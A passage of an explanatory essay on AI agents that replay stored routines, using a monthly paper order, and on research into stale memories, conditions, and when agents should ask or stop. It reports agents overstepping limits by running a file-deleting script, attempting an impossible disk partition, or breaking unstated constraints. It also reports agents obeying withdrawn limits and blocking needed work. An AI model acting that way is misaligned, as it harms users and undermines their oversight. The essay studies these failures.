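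Notes did less harm than a full conversation, perhaps because agents with notes were more likely to search the documentation. But when agents saved a skill, 92% of the accompanying notes contained the outdated field or value. El Hattami and colleagues found similar harm on GitLab, where agents did worse with old memories than with none.

Agents with outdated experience did worse the more practice they had. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten, by which point none of them looked anything up first. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated market, where the agents that learned fastest before a shift in demand were typically the slowest to revise their beliefs after it. An agent may therefore be least likely to question a routine that has worked every month for a year.

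### Getting the agent to check

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience, including the obvious one, telling them that something had changed.

| Added to the task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | not tested |
| "Check the documentation first", in the system prompt | 29% | not tested |
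| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |
| Service returns the stored result after each change | 79% | not tested |

The update notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation, but few agents checked it. Adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, lowered the success rate. Agents followed the instruction in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. They may have treated their earlier compliance as enough. In another test, one agent reasoned, "I already know the format from the previous search."

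Placing the same instruction beside the request made all the agents search. This almost completely solved the problem when the documentation contained the answer, but was nearly useless when it didn't. It also raised the average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 when nothing had changed.

*Read-back* means checking the stored result of an action instead of trusting the acknowledgement. For example, an agent that has scheduled a meeting opens the saved event, sees that it has no participants, and corrects it. Read-back was the only remedy that helped much in both settings. Agents still began with the outdated request, so they needed 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete, compared with about three for agents with valid experience. When the documentation didn't explain a number, they had to try different values and check the effect of each.

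Some agents read back the result of a change without being prompted. In the tests where the tool's definition was up to date, 94 of the 97 runs that began with an outdated request and then read back the result ended correctly. Of the 184 that began the same way but didn't read it back, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every change and succeeded in all its runs in these tests, while MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in 5%.

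Showing an agent the result of its change doesn't always lead it to correct an error. When the service returned the stored object after every change, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of those, the returned object showed the error, but the agent didn't correct it.

### Histories that already contain a check

Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history instead of having it do an earlier task. To test whether this matters, Xu and colleagues replaced the record of the agent's own earlier task with one they had written. In one version, the agent in the written record made its change, read back the result and confirmed it. In the other, it only said that it had finished.

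| Earlier task | Agents that read back in the final task | Success with outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Done by the agent itself | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a read-back | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without one | 17% | 58% |

The agents copied the check along with the rest of the procedure. A study that used the first kind of written history would therefore find that outdated experience lowers success by about 11 percentage points, even though the agents' own outdated experience lowers it by 54. Xu and colleagues suggest this underestimate may be one reason the problem has received little attention.

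It may be a good sign for learning from demonstrations, which also come from someone other than the agent. If the manager checks what she bought in her order history after paying, the agent might learn to do the same, provided the skill keeps that step. No agent in these experiments learned from a user's recording, so this is a guess.

The percentages may not carry over to other agents. The services were small and artificial, the tasks were short, and each change affected a single detail. Most of the six models were light and inexpensive and ran in a very simple program, and an agent with its own verification steps might do better. The researchers had not registered the tests with incomplete documentation in advance. In those tests, the earlier request also spelled out the old meaning, so agents had an explicit rule to follow.

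The user in these experiments also said exactly what she wanted each time, so the agent could compare the stored result with her request. In the paper order, read-back would catch the cartons, because the skill specifies one box and the order lists five, but it would miss the price, since the skill sets no limit on it.

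## Storing the reason for a routine and watching whether it still holds

When the office stops printing, even a read-back shows no mistake, because the skill specifies one box of Norden and the order history lists one. To skip the order, the agent would have to know why the manager wanted paper and find out that she no longer wants it.

Researchers who built planning software for robots worked on part of this problem decades ago. A robot that reuses a stored plan has to check whether the plan still makes sense, so they stored some of the reasons for the plan along with its steps.

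### Plans that include their own conditions

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes software for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes from room to room. After finding a plan, the software replaced the particular boxes and rooms with parameters and kept the plan for later problems. It stored the steps with a *triangle table*, which lists what each step needs and which earlier step, if any, provides it. Here is one for a shortened paper order.

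| | True at the start | Result of step 1 | Result of step 2 | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (open the Norden page) needs | Norden is on sale | | | |
| Step 2 (add to cart) needs | Norden is in stock | Norden page is open | | |
| Step 3 (place the order) needs | payment card is valid | | one box is in the cart | |
| The goal needs | | | | one box is on order |

The robot begins at the latest step from which the rest of the plan can still succeed. Before adding the paper to the cart, for example, an agent would check that the Norden page is open, that Norden is in stock and that the payment card is valid. The card isn't needed until step 3, but no step in the plan supplies a valid one, so the plan would fail without it. If an earlier run stopped with one box in the cart, the agent can go straight to step 3. If a box is already on order, the last row is satisfied and the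 agent does nothing.

The step-level checks for a redesigned page cover one row at a time. A triangle table also covers the remaining steps and the goal, so the wording of the goal matters. If the goal were "there is a spare box in the storeroom", the agent would skip a month in which a colleague had already bought paper. But the table doesn't check whether the goal still makes sense. If the office got rid of its printer and threw out the leftover paper, the goal would be unmet and every precondition would hold, so the agent would buy paper the office no longer needed.

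Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) went further in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*. Their planner records the facts behind each choice, including facts about the options it rejected, and monitors only those facts. If it had chosen Norden because Norden was the cheapest, it would also watch the store brand's price. A drop to $22 would make it reconsider, even though Norden's price and every precondition for buying it had not changed. If it had rejected the store brand for jamming the printer, it would watch for a new printer instead.

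So the same purchase needs different monitors depending on the reason for it. Their planner could record its reasons because it made its own choices, but the manager's agent copies her choice from a recording that mostly leaves the reasons out.

### When to give up a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990) begin *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* with a household robot named Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, finds out which brand Willie has bought, and says never mind. Willie brings the beer anyway, because its makers designed it to keep a goal until it achieves the goal or the goal becomes impossible.

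To avoid this, Cohen and Levesque make a goal depend on a further condition. Let p be the goal and q the reason for having it. The agent may give up p only if

it believes p is true, or it believes p will never be true, or it believes q is false.

For Willie, p is that the owner has a beer and q is that the owner wants one. For the paper order, p could be "there is a spare box in the storeroom" and q "the office prints". A full storeroom satisfies the first condition, and Norden ending production might satisfy the second, but only the third applies if the office has stopped printing.

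All three conditions refer to what the agent believes. An agent that stores the right reason but never receives news about the printer will keep ordering paper, and the definition doesn't count this as an error. The definition also doesn't specify how often the agent should check.

The philosopher Michael Bratman considered when people should reconsider their plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People form intentions partly so that they don't have to keep deciding the same thing, and they would lose this benefit if they reconsidered at every step. Bratman argues that people rely on habits of reconsidering some plans and leaving others alone. Such a habit can be reasonable if it serves the person well overall, even if it sometimes leads her to carry on with a plan she would have dropped had she thought about it. Agents may pick up similar habits. In Xu and colleagues'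 calendar tests, agents stopped looking things up after enough successful runs, though nobody had decided that this was a sensible time to stop.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured the trade-off between finishing a plan and reconsidering it in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their simulated agents moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before making another, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. The world kept changing while an agent planned. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had gone. Bold agents also did better if they reconsidered when their target disappeared, which is close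 to monitoring the reason for the plan.

An office stops printing once in many years, so the agent has little reason to check whether it still prints between two clicks of the same order. But a month passes between orders, and a check takes little effort by comparison, so the agent can reasonably check at the start of each run and rely on the result until the run ends.

### Four conditions for the paper order

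The manager could add four lines to her skill.

| Condition | Text |
|---|---|
| Reason | The office prints about one box of paper a month. |
| Stock condition | Order only if there is no unopened box in the storeroom. |
| Price limit | Pay at most $40, including delivery. |
| Expiry date | Stop after 31 December unless the manager renews the routine. |

Each of them catches different changes.

| Change | Reason | Stock condition | Price limit | Expiry date |
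|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement takes the first slot | no | no | only above $40 | no |
| Norden rises to $58 | no | no | yes | no |
| A colleague has already bought paper | no | yes | no | no |
| The office stops printing with a box left over | if the agent finds out | yes | no | after 31 December |
| The office stops printing and clears out the storeroom | if the agent finds out | no | no | after 31 December |

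None of the four reliably catches the advertisement, which requires step-level checks. The stock condition works even if nobody tells the agent that printing has stopped, but it uses low stock as a proxy for need. In the last row, the storeroom is empty because nobody needs paper, yet the condition is still met and the agent buys more. The condition also requires a person or device to tell the agent what is in the storeroom.

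An expiry date requires no information about the office, but unwanted orders can continue until that date. Suppose the manager approves twelve monthly orders at a time, and the office is equally likely to stop printing after any one of them. The agent then places an average of 5.5 unwanted orders, which cost $132. If she approves three at a time, the average falls to one unwanted order, which costs $24. However, she has to renew the routine four times a year, and this only helps if she considers whether the office still needs the orders each time instead of just clicking "renew".

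Ordinary code can enforce the stock condition, the price limit and the expiry date. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes a record-and-replay agent with similar "check functions", which users can write themselves or have software generate from a description. The stored reason is harder to turn into code because it covers events that nobody listed in advance, such as a new paperless policy, a move to a smaller building or a printer lease that ran out. No other line would let an agent respond to all of these before the next order.

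### What a payment mandate can hold

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already stores some conditions in a form that a seller can check. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the original design, in which a signed, tamper-evident *intent mandate* recorded the user's instruction. Once the agent had found something suitable, a *cart mandate* authorized that particular purchase. The agent could create the cart mandate itself if the user had approved the task in advance and the purchase met her conditions exactly.

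Those conditions could be quite loose. One sample intent mandate from AP2 included the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", a requirement that the purchase be refundable, and an expiry time, but no specific shop or product.

The newer version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has no separate intent mandate. The user signs "open" mandates containing constraints, and later the agent signs "closed" mandates for one specific order. The seller and the payment provider then use ordinary code, with no language model, to verify that the order satisfies the constraints. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying shoes when their price falls below $100. The agent has to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check before leaving the agent to work alone.

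Most of the manager's conditions fit this format. AP2's payment constraints include an amount range, a total budget and rules for repeated use, and its checkout constraints cover products and sellers.

| The manager's condition | Closest constraint in AP2 |
|---|---|
| One box of Norden A4 | acceptable products and quantity |
| This supplier only | allowed merchants |
| At most $40 | amount range |
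| One order a month | rules for repeated use, with a budget |
| Nothing after 31 December | expiry time |
| No unopened box left | none |
| The office still prints | none |

"The cheapest A4 paper" would also be hard to express, because the product constraint compares the cart with a fixed list, not with everything else on sale.

Developers can define new constraints, but each needs an algorithm for evaluating it. A seller can compare a price with a limit, but it can't see what is in the manager's storeroom or find out whether she still has a printer, and she might not want it to. The protocol also lets a seller that is unsure about an order bring the user back to confirm it, but a supplier has no obvious reason to be unsure about one box of paper.

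AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate for sneakers lasts one hour. For a monthly order, this could mean one mandate for the whole year or a new one each month. Monthly mandates would let the manager decline the paper each time, but they would also bring back much of the work she had hoped to hand over. With a yearly mandate, the agent has to store the reason for the order in its own records and keep checking whether it still holds.

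### Noticing that the reason has gone

Suppose the agent can read the office's email, and someone writes, "The printer goes back to the leasing company on Friday." The message doesn't mention paper, so to act on it, the agent has to work out what it implies for a routine stored months ago.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether language models can make this kind of connection. In one example, a user says that she enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later she mentions that she broke her leg playing basketball, but not that she has stopped cycling. The researchers created 400 pairs of statements like these and placed each pair among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in total. They then tested the model in three ways. For the cyclist, they asked whether she still cycled to work, and requested a maintenance plan for the bike she rides every day and a commuting plan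 for the week.

In some pairs, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the one about the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models.

| Type of request | Same fact changes | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
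| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the new fact but mentions neither | 71% | 55% |

The paper order is most like the 14% case. A scheduled instruction to order the monthly paper presupposes that the office needs paper, and the printer's return affects that need only indirectly. If the skill instead began with the question "Does the office still print?", the task would be closer to the first row, where the same model scored 69%. This change would be easy to make, but nobody has tested it on a stored routine.

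The scores probably don't transfer directly. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better. The tested models answered questions and made plans in a chat, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would go through with a purchase. A few of the scenarios also require a large inference. In one, the model is supposed to infer that a user no longer lives in Portland from her finding a bark scorpion in her boot.

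Memory systems also failed after finding the new information. LightMem, the best of the existing systems in the test, retrieved it for 77.5% of the requests that took the old fact for granted, and still gave the wrong answer to 99% of those. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) similarly reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions despite having all the necessary evidence. Two language-model judges attributed 16 of these failures to an outdated view of the situation, though human annotators tended to use that label less often.

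Chao and colleagues also built a system that deals with the conflict when the news arrives, before anyone makes a request. It looks for older memories that the news might affect, directly or indirectly, and marks those that no longer hold. With the old GPT-4o-mini model, the system raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two types of request. On the third, it scored only 32% and 43%, below Gemini, so it was much better at rejecting an old assumption than at making a new plan.

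For the paper order, such a system would only need to reject the old assumption. When the email about the printer arrived, it could search the agent's routines for any that depended on printing. Writing the reason down would help this search, because "the office prints about one box of paper a month" is much easier to connect with a printer than a list of clicks on a supplier's website is.

An exact link between a plan and the facts behind it would be more reliable than a search. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) store each plan with the versions of the facts it was based on. In their example, one agent makes a shipping plan from version 3 of a customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirements and ships the order. A check for outdated information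 finds nothing, because both items are the newest versions.

Their system, PlanFence, runs a different check just before an important action. For every fact x that the plan depends on, it requires

F(x) = C(x) = H(x),

where F(x) is the version behind the plan, C(x) is the version in the acting agent's memory, and H(x) is the version that the fact's owner holds now. In the example F is 3 while C and H are both 4. The system then requests a new plan from the current facts, and if the check fails again, it blocks the action.

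The researchers ran 30 workflows involving reservations, order fulfillment and software deployment, and changed one requirement in each after planning. Agents that only refreshed their facts carried out the old plan all 30 times, while all 30 workflows ended correctly with PlanFence. The difference is partly built into the comparison, since the first method never checks what the plan was based on. Still, it shows how an agent can have all the current facts and do the wrong thing because it is following an old decision.

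This method would require linking the manager's skill to a record such as the office's equipment list, and someone would have to keep that record up to date. PlanFence only compares versions, so adding a desk to the list could also trigger a fresh plan if the whole list counted as one fact. If nobody removes the printer from the list, or if the skill isn't linked to it, the check passes and the agent orders the paper.

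### Conditions that agents ignore, lose or spread

Extra lines in a skill help only if the agent applies them. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three attempts at each task: one without earlier experience, one with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and one with a skill written from the same records. They made 528 such comparisons on command-line and other software tasks, and a language model classified how each attempt went.

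| | No experience | Records | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Misapplied or ignored guidance | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Failed over the software environment | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The 10.0% is better read as a failure rate than as an increase over 0.8%, because an agent without a skill has hardly any guidance to misapply. It is still high for a method that helped overall. Jiang and colleagues report that the skill often contained plausible advice, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition, or carried over an assumption that was no longer true. Their category also includes agents that ignored good advice, so the 10.0% doesn't show how often agents followed a skill too closely. None of the tasks involved replaying a user's demonstration on a website.

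An agent may also delete a condition while trying to improve its notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 19 grid puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write general lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. With those lessons, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons in one pass from all the solutions, it still solved all 19.

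One cause Zhang and colleagues identify is that rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. An agent that revised the paper skill after every order might shorten "buy Norden if it costs at most $40" to "buy Norden", especially if the price had been $24 every time. Their evidence comes from puzzles and may not apply to shopping, but the manager could avoid this risk by keeping her four conditions in a separate file that the agent can read but not change.

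Conversely, a preference can spread to tasks where it doesn't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents memories about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one case, a memory that the user liked to skim novels could lead the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation when merging a large product catalog. In 105 such cases, memories that expressed a trait like thrift or impatience led eight models to change 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories.

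These are worst-case figures. The researchers revised each case up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as strong as possible, and they say their test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Part of the effect came from shared wording, such as a memory and a setting that both contained "quick". When the researchers gave each task a set of memories written for another task, without the shared words, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

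The results suggest that it matters where the agent stores the manager's reasons. If she says "I always take the cheapest" while ordering paper, a general memory system might save that she prefers cheap options, and the agent might later choose the cheapest backup service for the company's files. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often removed the context in this way, turning a personal preference into a general rule. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, which was still far above the 7% with neutral memories.

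They also tried a filter that removed memories unrelated to the task. It worked perfectly on their own cases, where private and professional matters were clearly separate. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10.3% of the irrelevant memories and kept only 61.0% of the relevant ones. For example, a user's interest in the ethics of Peter Singer is relevant to planning her meals because it suggests she is a vegetarian, but seeing the connection takes some inference. A filter like this might similarly discard the message about the printer because it doesn't mention paper. Storing "the cheapest" inside the paper skill seems safer than relying on a filter to keep it out of other tasks.

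### When the condition itself is out of date

The manager's conditions can become outdated, like the rest of her routine. Suppose the office gets a new printer that works only with Norden paper, and she writes in an email that the $40 limit no longer applies. If the skill still includes the limit, the agent will refuse to buy paper the office now needs.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested agents in a similar position. Each agent took over a business with six one-line memories and could look up the original records behind two of them before deciding what to do. One memory advised against repeating a discount because it had driven customers away. In half the runs, a newer record had withdrawn that advice, but the agent could find this out only by looking up the memory's source.

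In the first set of runs, with six models, agents looked up the source of the warning 20.1% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral facts, agents looked up the same memory 66.9% of the time. They apparently treated a clearly stated limit as settled. When a newer record had withdrawn the warning, they still followed it in 77.3% of runs.

The agents understood the correction once they saw it. All 32 that chose to look up the right record then made the decision it supported. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show agents that record, the number that made the right decision rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. This isn't a practical remedy, because the software needed to know in advance which memory was outdated, but it shows that the problem is in what agents choose to check.

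One simpler remedy, displaying the date of the newest record beside each memory, made little difference to what agents looked up, much as an update notice did little for the agents with outdated experience in Xu and colleagues' tests. Another, a one-sentence instruction to agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action under consideration, worked as well as choosing the record for them. In a version with three such limits, one of them outdated, the instruction raised the share of right decisions by 89.3 percentage points, and choosing the record raised it by 88.7. Giving agents four lookups instead of two also made them check the right memory far more often, 88.7% of the time.

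The agents in this experiment made mistakes by obeying a limit that no longer applied. An agent that keeps buying paper for an office without a printer has the opposite problem, because it acts when it should hold back. Under the rule that worked, the agent would check the $40 limit, but probably not the line "the office prints about one box of paper a month", because that line doesn't limit anything. The manager would have to write it as a limit too, for example "do not order paper unless the office still prints".

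## Deciding whether to proceed, ask or stop

The agent will eventually find something on the supplier's site that the manager's skill doesn't cover, however carefully she writes it. It can then place the order, ask her, or skip the order. The best choice depends on how likely the order is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What a question is worth

Let p be the probability that the manager wouldn't want the order, L the loss if the agent places it anyway, and c the cost of interrupting her. If she always answers correctly, the agent should ask when

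p × L > c.

Suppose a wrong order costs the user $40, counting the overpayment and the trouble of returning the box, and answering a question takes $2 worth of her time. The agent should then ask whenever the probability that the order is wrong is above 2/40, or 5%.

In the month when Norden costs $58 and the store brand $22, the probabilities calculated earlier from her recordings give these decisions.

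| What the agent goes by | Chance that Norden is wrong | Expected loss from buying it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary order | 53% | $21 | ask |
| The same, plus an order in which Norden was neither first nor cheapest | 1% | under $1 | buy at $58 |
| The same two orders, with "Norden" split equally into "at any price" and "at about this price" | 51% | $20 | ask |

The last two rows use the same recordings, but adding a price limit to the list of possible intents raises the estimated chance of error from 1% to 51%. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the right intent is missing from the list. To check for this, an agent could have its language model suggest more intents and repeat the calculation. If one ordinary suggestion raises the estimate this much, the agent had little reason to trust the original estimate.

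If the agent skips the order and the office needs paper, someone has to go to a shop, which might cost $10. That is more than asking a question costs, but much less than the $21 the agent can expect to lose by buying Norden after one ordinary order. So if the manager is on vacation and doesn't reply, the agent should skip the order and not treat her silence as approval. Skipping without asking makes sense only when the chance that the office needs paper is below 20%, for instance after an email about returning the printer.

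### Disagreement and unfamiliar pages

An agent rarely has good probabilities for all this, so designers use simpler signals to decide when it should ask. One is disagreement among the intents that still fit, as in the version space for the paper order. The agent doesn't need exact probabilities to use this signal, and it can ask about the point on which the intents differ. But it misses any change that affects all the remaining intents in the same way, such as the end of printing. And if "Norden" is the only intent left, there is no disagreement to prompt a question when the price is $58.

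The agent can also ask the user when something on the current page is far outside the range seen in the recording and earlier runs. A price of $58 is far from $24, whichever intents are on the list. However, this check can also flag a harmless change, such as a new logo, and may miss a slow rise in price.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested both uncertainty and unfamiliarity as signals for when to ask for help. It used the coin agent, which runs to the right-hand end of a level wherever the coin is. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next move. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places.

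At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make, under five different measures of uncertainty. Over 1,000 levels, it always did better with help than without, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. A shopping agent with the same habit would ask about the paper after paying for it.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector to find unfamiliar scenes. Asking at random moments clearly beat the five measures of uncertainty, and the detector did only about as well as random asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many came early, before the agent had made its mistake.

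To find out what the agent was missing, they trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask. A real system couldn't do this, because the situations it will face aren't available for training. The program that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation of the scene asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all, since it could earn its reward in training without doing so.

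A language model can read a price, so it is unlikely to miss the $58 in this way. But even a perfect detector can't react to what is outside its input, such as the manager's printer. A question asked at random doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the agent's input.

### Calibrated confidence

KnowNo, a robot system, asks for help often enough to meet a chosen success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model suggests four next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

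Since these probabilities can be badly wrong, the software first checks the model on N earlier cases for which people have supplied the right answer. For each case it calculates

score = 1 − (probability the model gave the right option).

The software sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call this score q. In a new case, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, and these options form the *prediction set*. If the set contains only one option, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks. The set includes the right option with a probability of at least 1 − ε, even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

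For an error rate of 5%, the software needs at least 19 earlier cases, and with exactly 19, q is their highest score. Suppose that in 19 earlier shopping decisions, the lowest probability the model assigned to the right choice was 0.20. After one ordinary order, Norden has a probability of 0.47 in the $58 month and the store brand about 0.41. Both are above 0.20, so both stay in the set and the agent asks. After the more informative second order, only Norden remains, at 0.99, and the agent buys it.

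In simulations, KnowNo came closer to its target success rate than the alternatives, and across the experiments it needed 10% to 24% less human help. On a real robot in an office kitchen, it still asked for help in 67% of tasks, compared with 81% for a simpler method that planned equally well.

Ren and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes the person answers correctly and the robot identifies the objects correctly. New cases must also come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and a supplier's prices may well not. The guarantee also holds only on average. If Norden is the right choice in 19 months out of 20, an agent that always buys it without asking meets a 95% target, even though it is wrong in the one month when asking would have helped.

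The fifth option is a sensible precaution because it lets the model indicate that the right answer may be missing from the list. For the paper order, it could cover a price limit that nobody had thought of, provided the model gives that option enough probability to stay in the set.

| Change | Disagreement | Unfamiliar input | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norden at $58, "Norden" and "cheapest" both fit | asks | asks | asks |
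| Norden at $58, only "Norden" is left | misses it | asks | probably misses it |
| Norden at $24, store brand at $22, both intents fit | asks | probably misses it | asks |
| The office stops printing | misses it | misses it | misses it |

In the third row, the miss does no harm. The wrong box would cost the manager at most about $2 more, so it isn't worth asking her a question that takes $2 of her time. An agent that asks at every disagreement should first check how much a wrong choice could cost.

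In the case in the last row, the agent should ask without waiting for a signal. Suppose the office has a 1% chance of giving up printing in any month. After six months without news, the chance that it has stopped is 5.9%, above the 5% threshold. The agent should therefore ask about twice a year whether the office still needs paper. An expiry date has the same effect.

### How often agents ask or stop

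Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term *blind goal-directedness* for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 in each of three groups. In the first group, the instruction was harmless on its own, but the context made it harmful. In the second, the instruction left out something important, and in the third, it asked for something contradictory or impossible.

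In one task from the second group, the user asks the agent to run the script that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and that script deleted all the files.

A language-model judge labeled 80.8% of attempts by nine models as blindly goal-directed and 41.3% as fully carrying out the unwanted action. For the tasks with missing information, the figures were 74.0% and 42.6%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behavior. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

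Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step helped, reducing Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1%. But some agents recognized a problem and carried on. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, then tried to create it because the user had requested it. The manager's agent could similarly note that $58 is a lot for a box of paper, then buy it because the skill specifies "Norden".

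*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when an instruction makes no sense. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to click "delete" to save a file. Others didn't match the screen, such as one to click the red button when all the buttons were blue. The table shows how often two models acted correctly on ordinary instructions and how often they stopped when they should have.

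| Model | Correct on ordinary instructions | Stopped when the instruction contradicted itself | Stopped when it didn't match the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, told to check feasibility first | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check feasibility first | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |

The extra instruction reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, so it seems well worth including. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, did better when its internal activity was also altered whenever that activity resembled its response to a faulty instruction. It then stopped in 84.2% of cases of one kind of conflict and 71.4% of the other, while its score on ordinary instructions fell by only one percentage point.

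An order for Norden at $58, however, contains no contradiction. The agent can finish the task even though one of the user's conditions is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied cases like this by removing or blurring parts of the instructions for 48 software tasks. The study tested five models, each in four harnesses (the programs that give a model tools and context).

When the instructions omitted constraints, such as which data was off limits, the agents completed 77.5% of tasks but kept to the missing constraints in only 4.7% of runs. Nobody can expect an agent to obey a rule it has never read, but the agents could have asked what the rules were. If someone had fully answered every question they did ask, the share of runs that finished the task within the rules would have risen from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to an estimated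 3.2% when constraints were missing.

Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't continue. This is reassuring when a routine breaks, but not when it misgeneralizes, because then nothing stops the agent. The harness also made a difference. Across all the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

More recent models don't seem to have solved the problem. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents first-person video, as if from smart glasses, along with requests about things the wearer could see. In 28 tasks, several objects fit the request, and one question would have settled which one the wearer meant. Six models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, together asked in 3 of 168 runs, and all three runs succeeded.

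As with the coin agent, counting successes misses the problem. Many runs also succeeded without the agent asking a question. The researchers reviewed 78 successes by four of the models and found that in 69 of them, the agent had made its choice while at least two objects still fit.

The ability to ask has made a large difference in other settings. *AmbiBench* (2026) tested phone agents, and two that could not ask the user questions completed none of the ambiguous tasks, although one of them completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions. An agent that was worse at carrying out tasks but could ask questions completed more of the ambiguous tasks than either.

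Developers can also train agents to ask. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often on complex tasks. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Neither comparison measures whether it asks at the right moments, and neither comes from unattended replays of a recorded task.

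### Approving without reading

The manager could tell the agent to confirm every order. She would then see the $58 price before paying, if she read the message.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

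The company was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had approved actions automatically.

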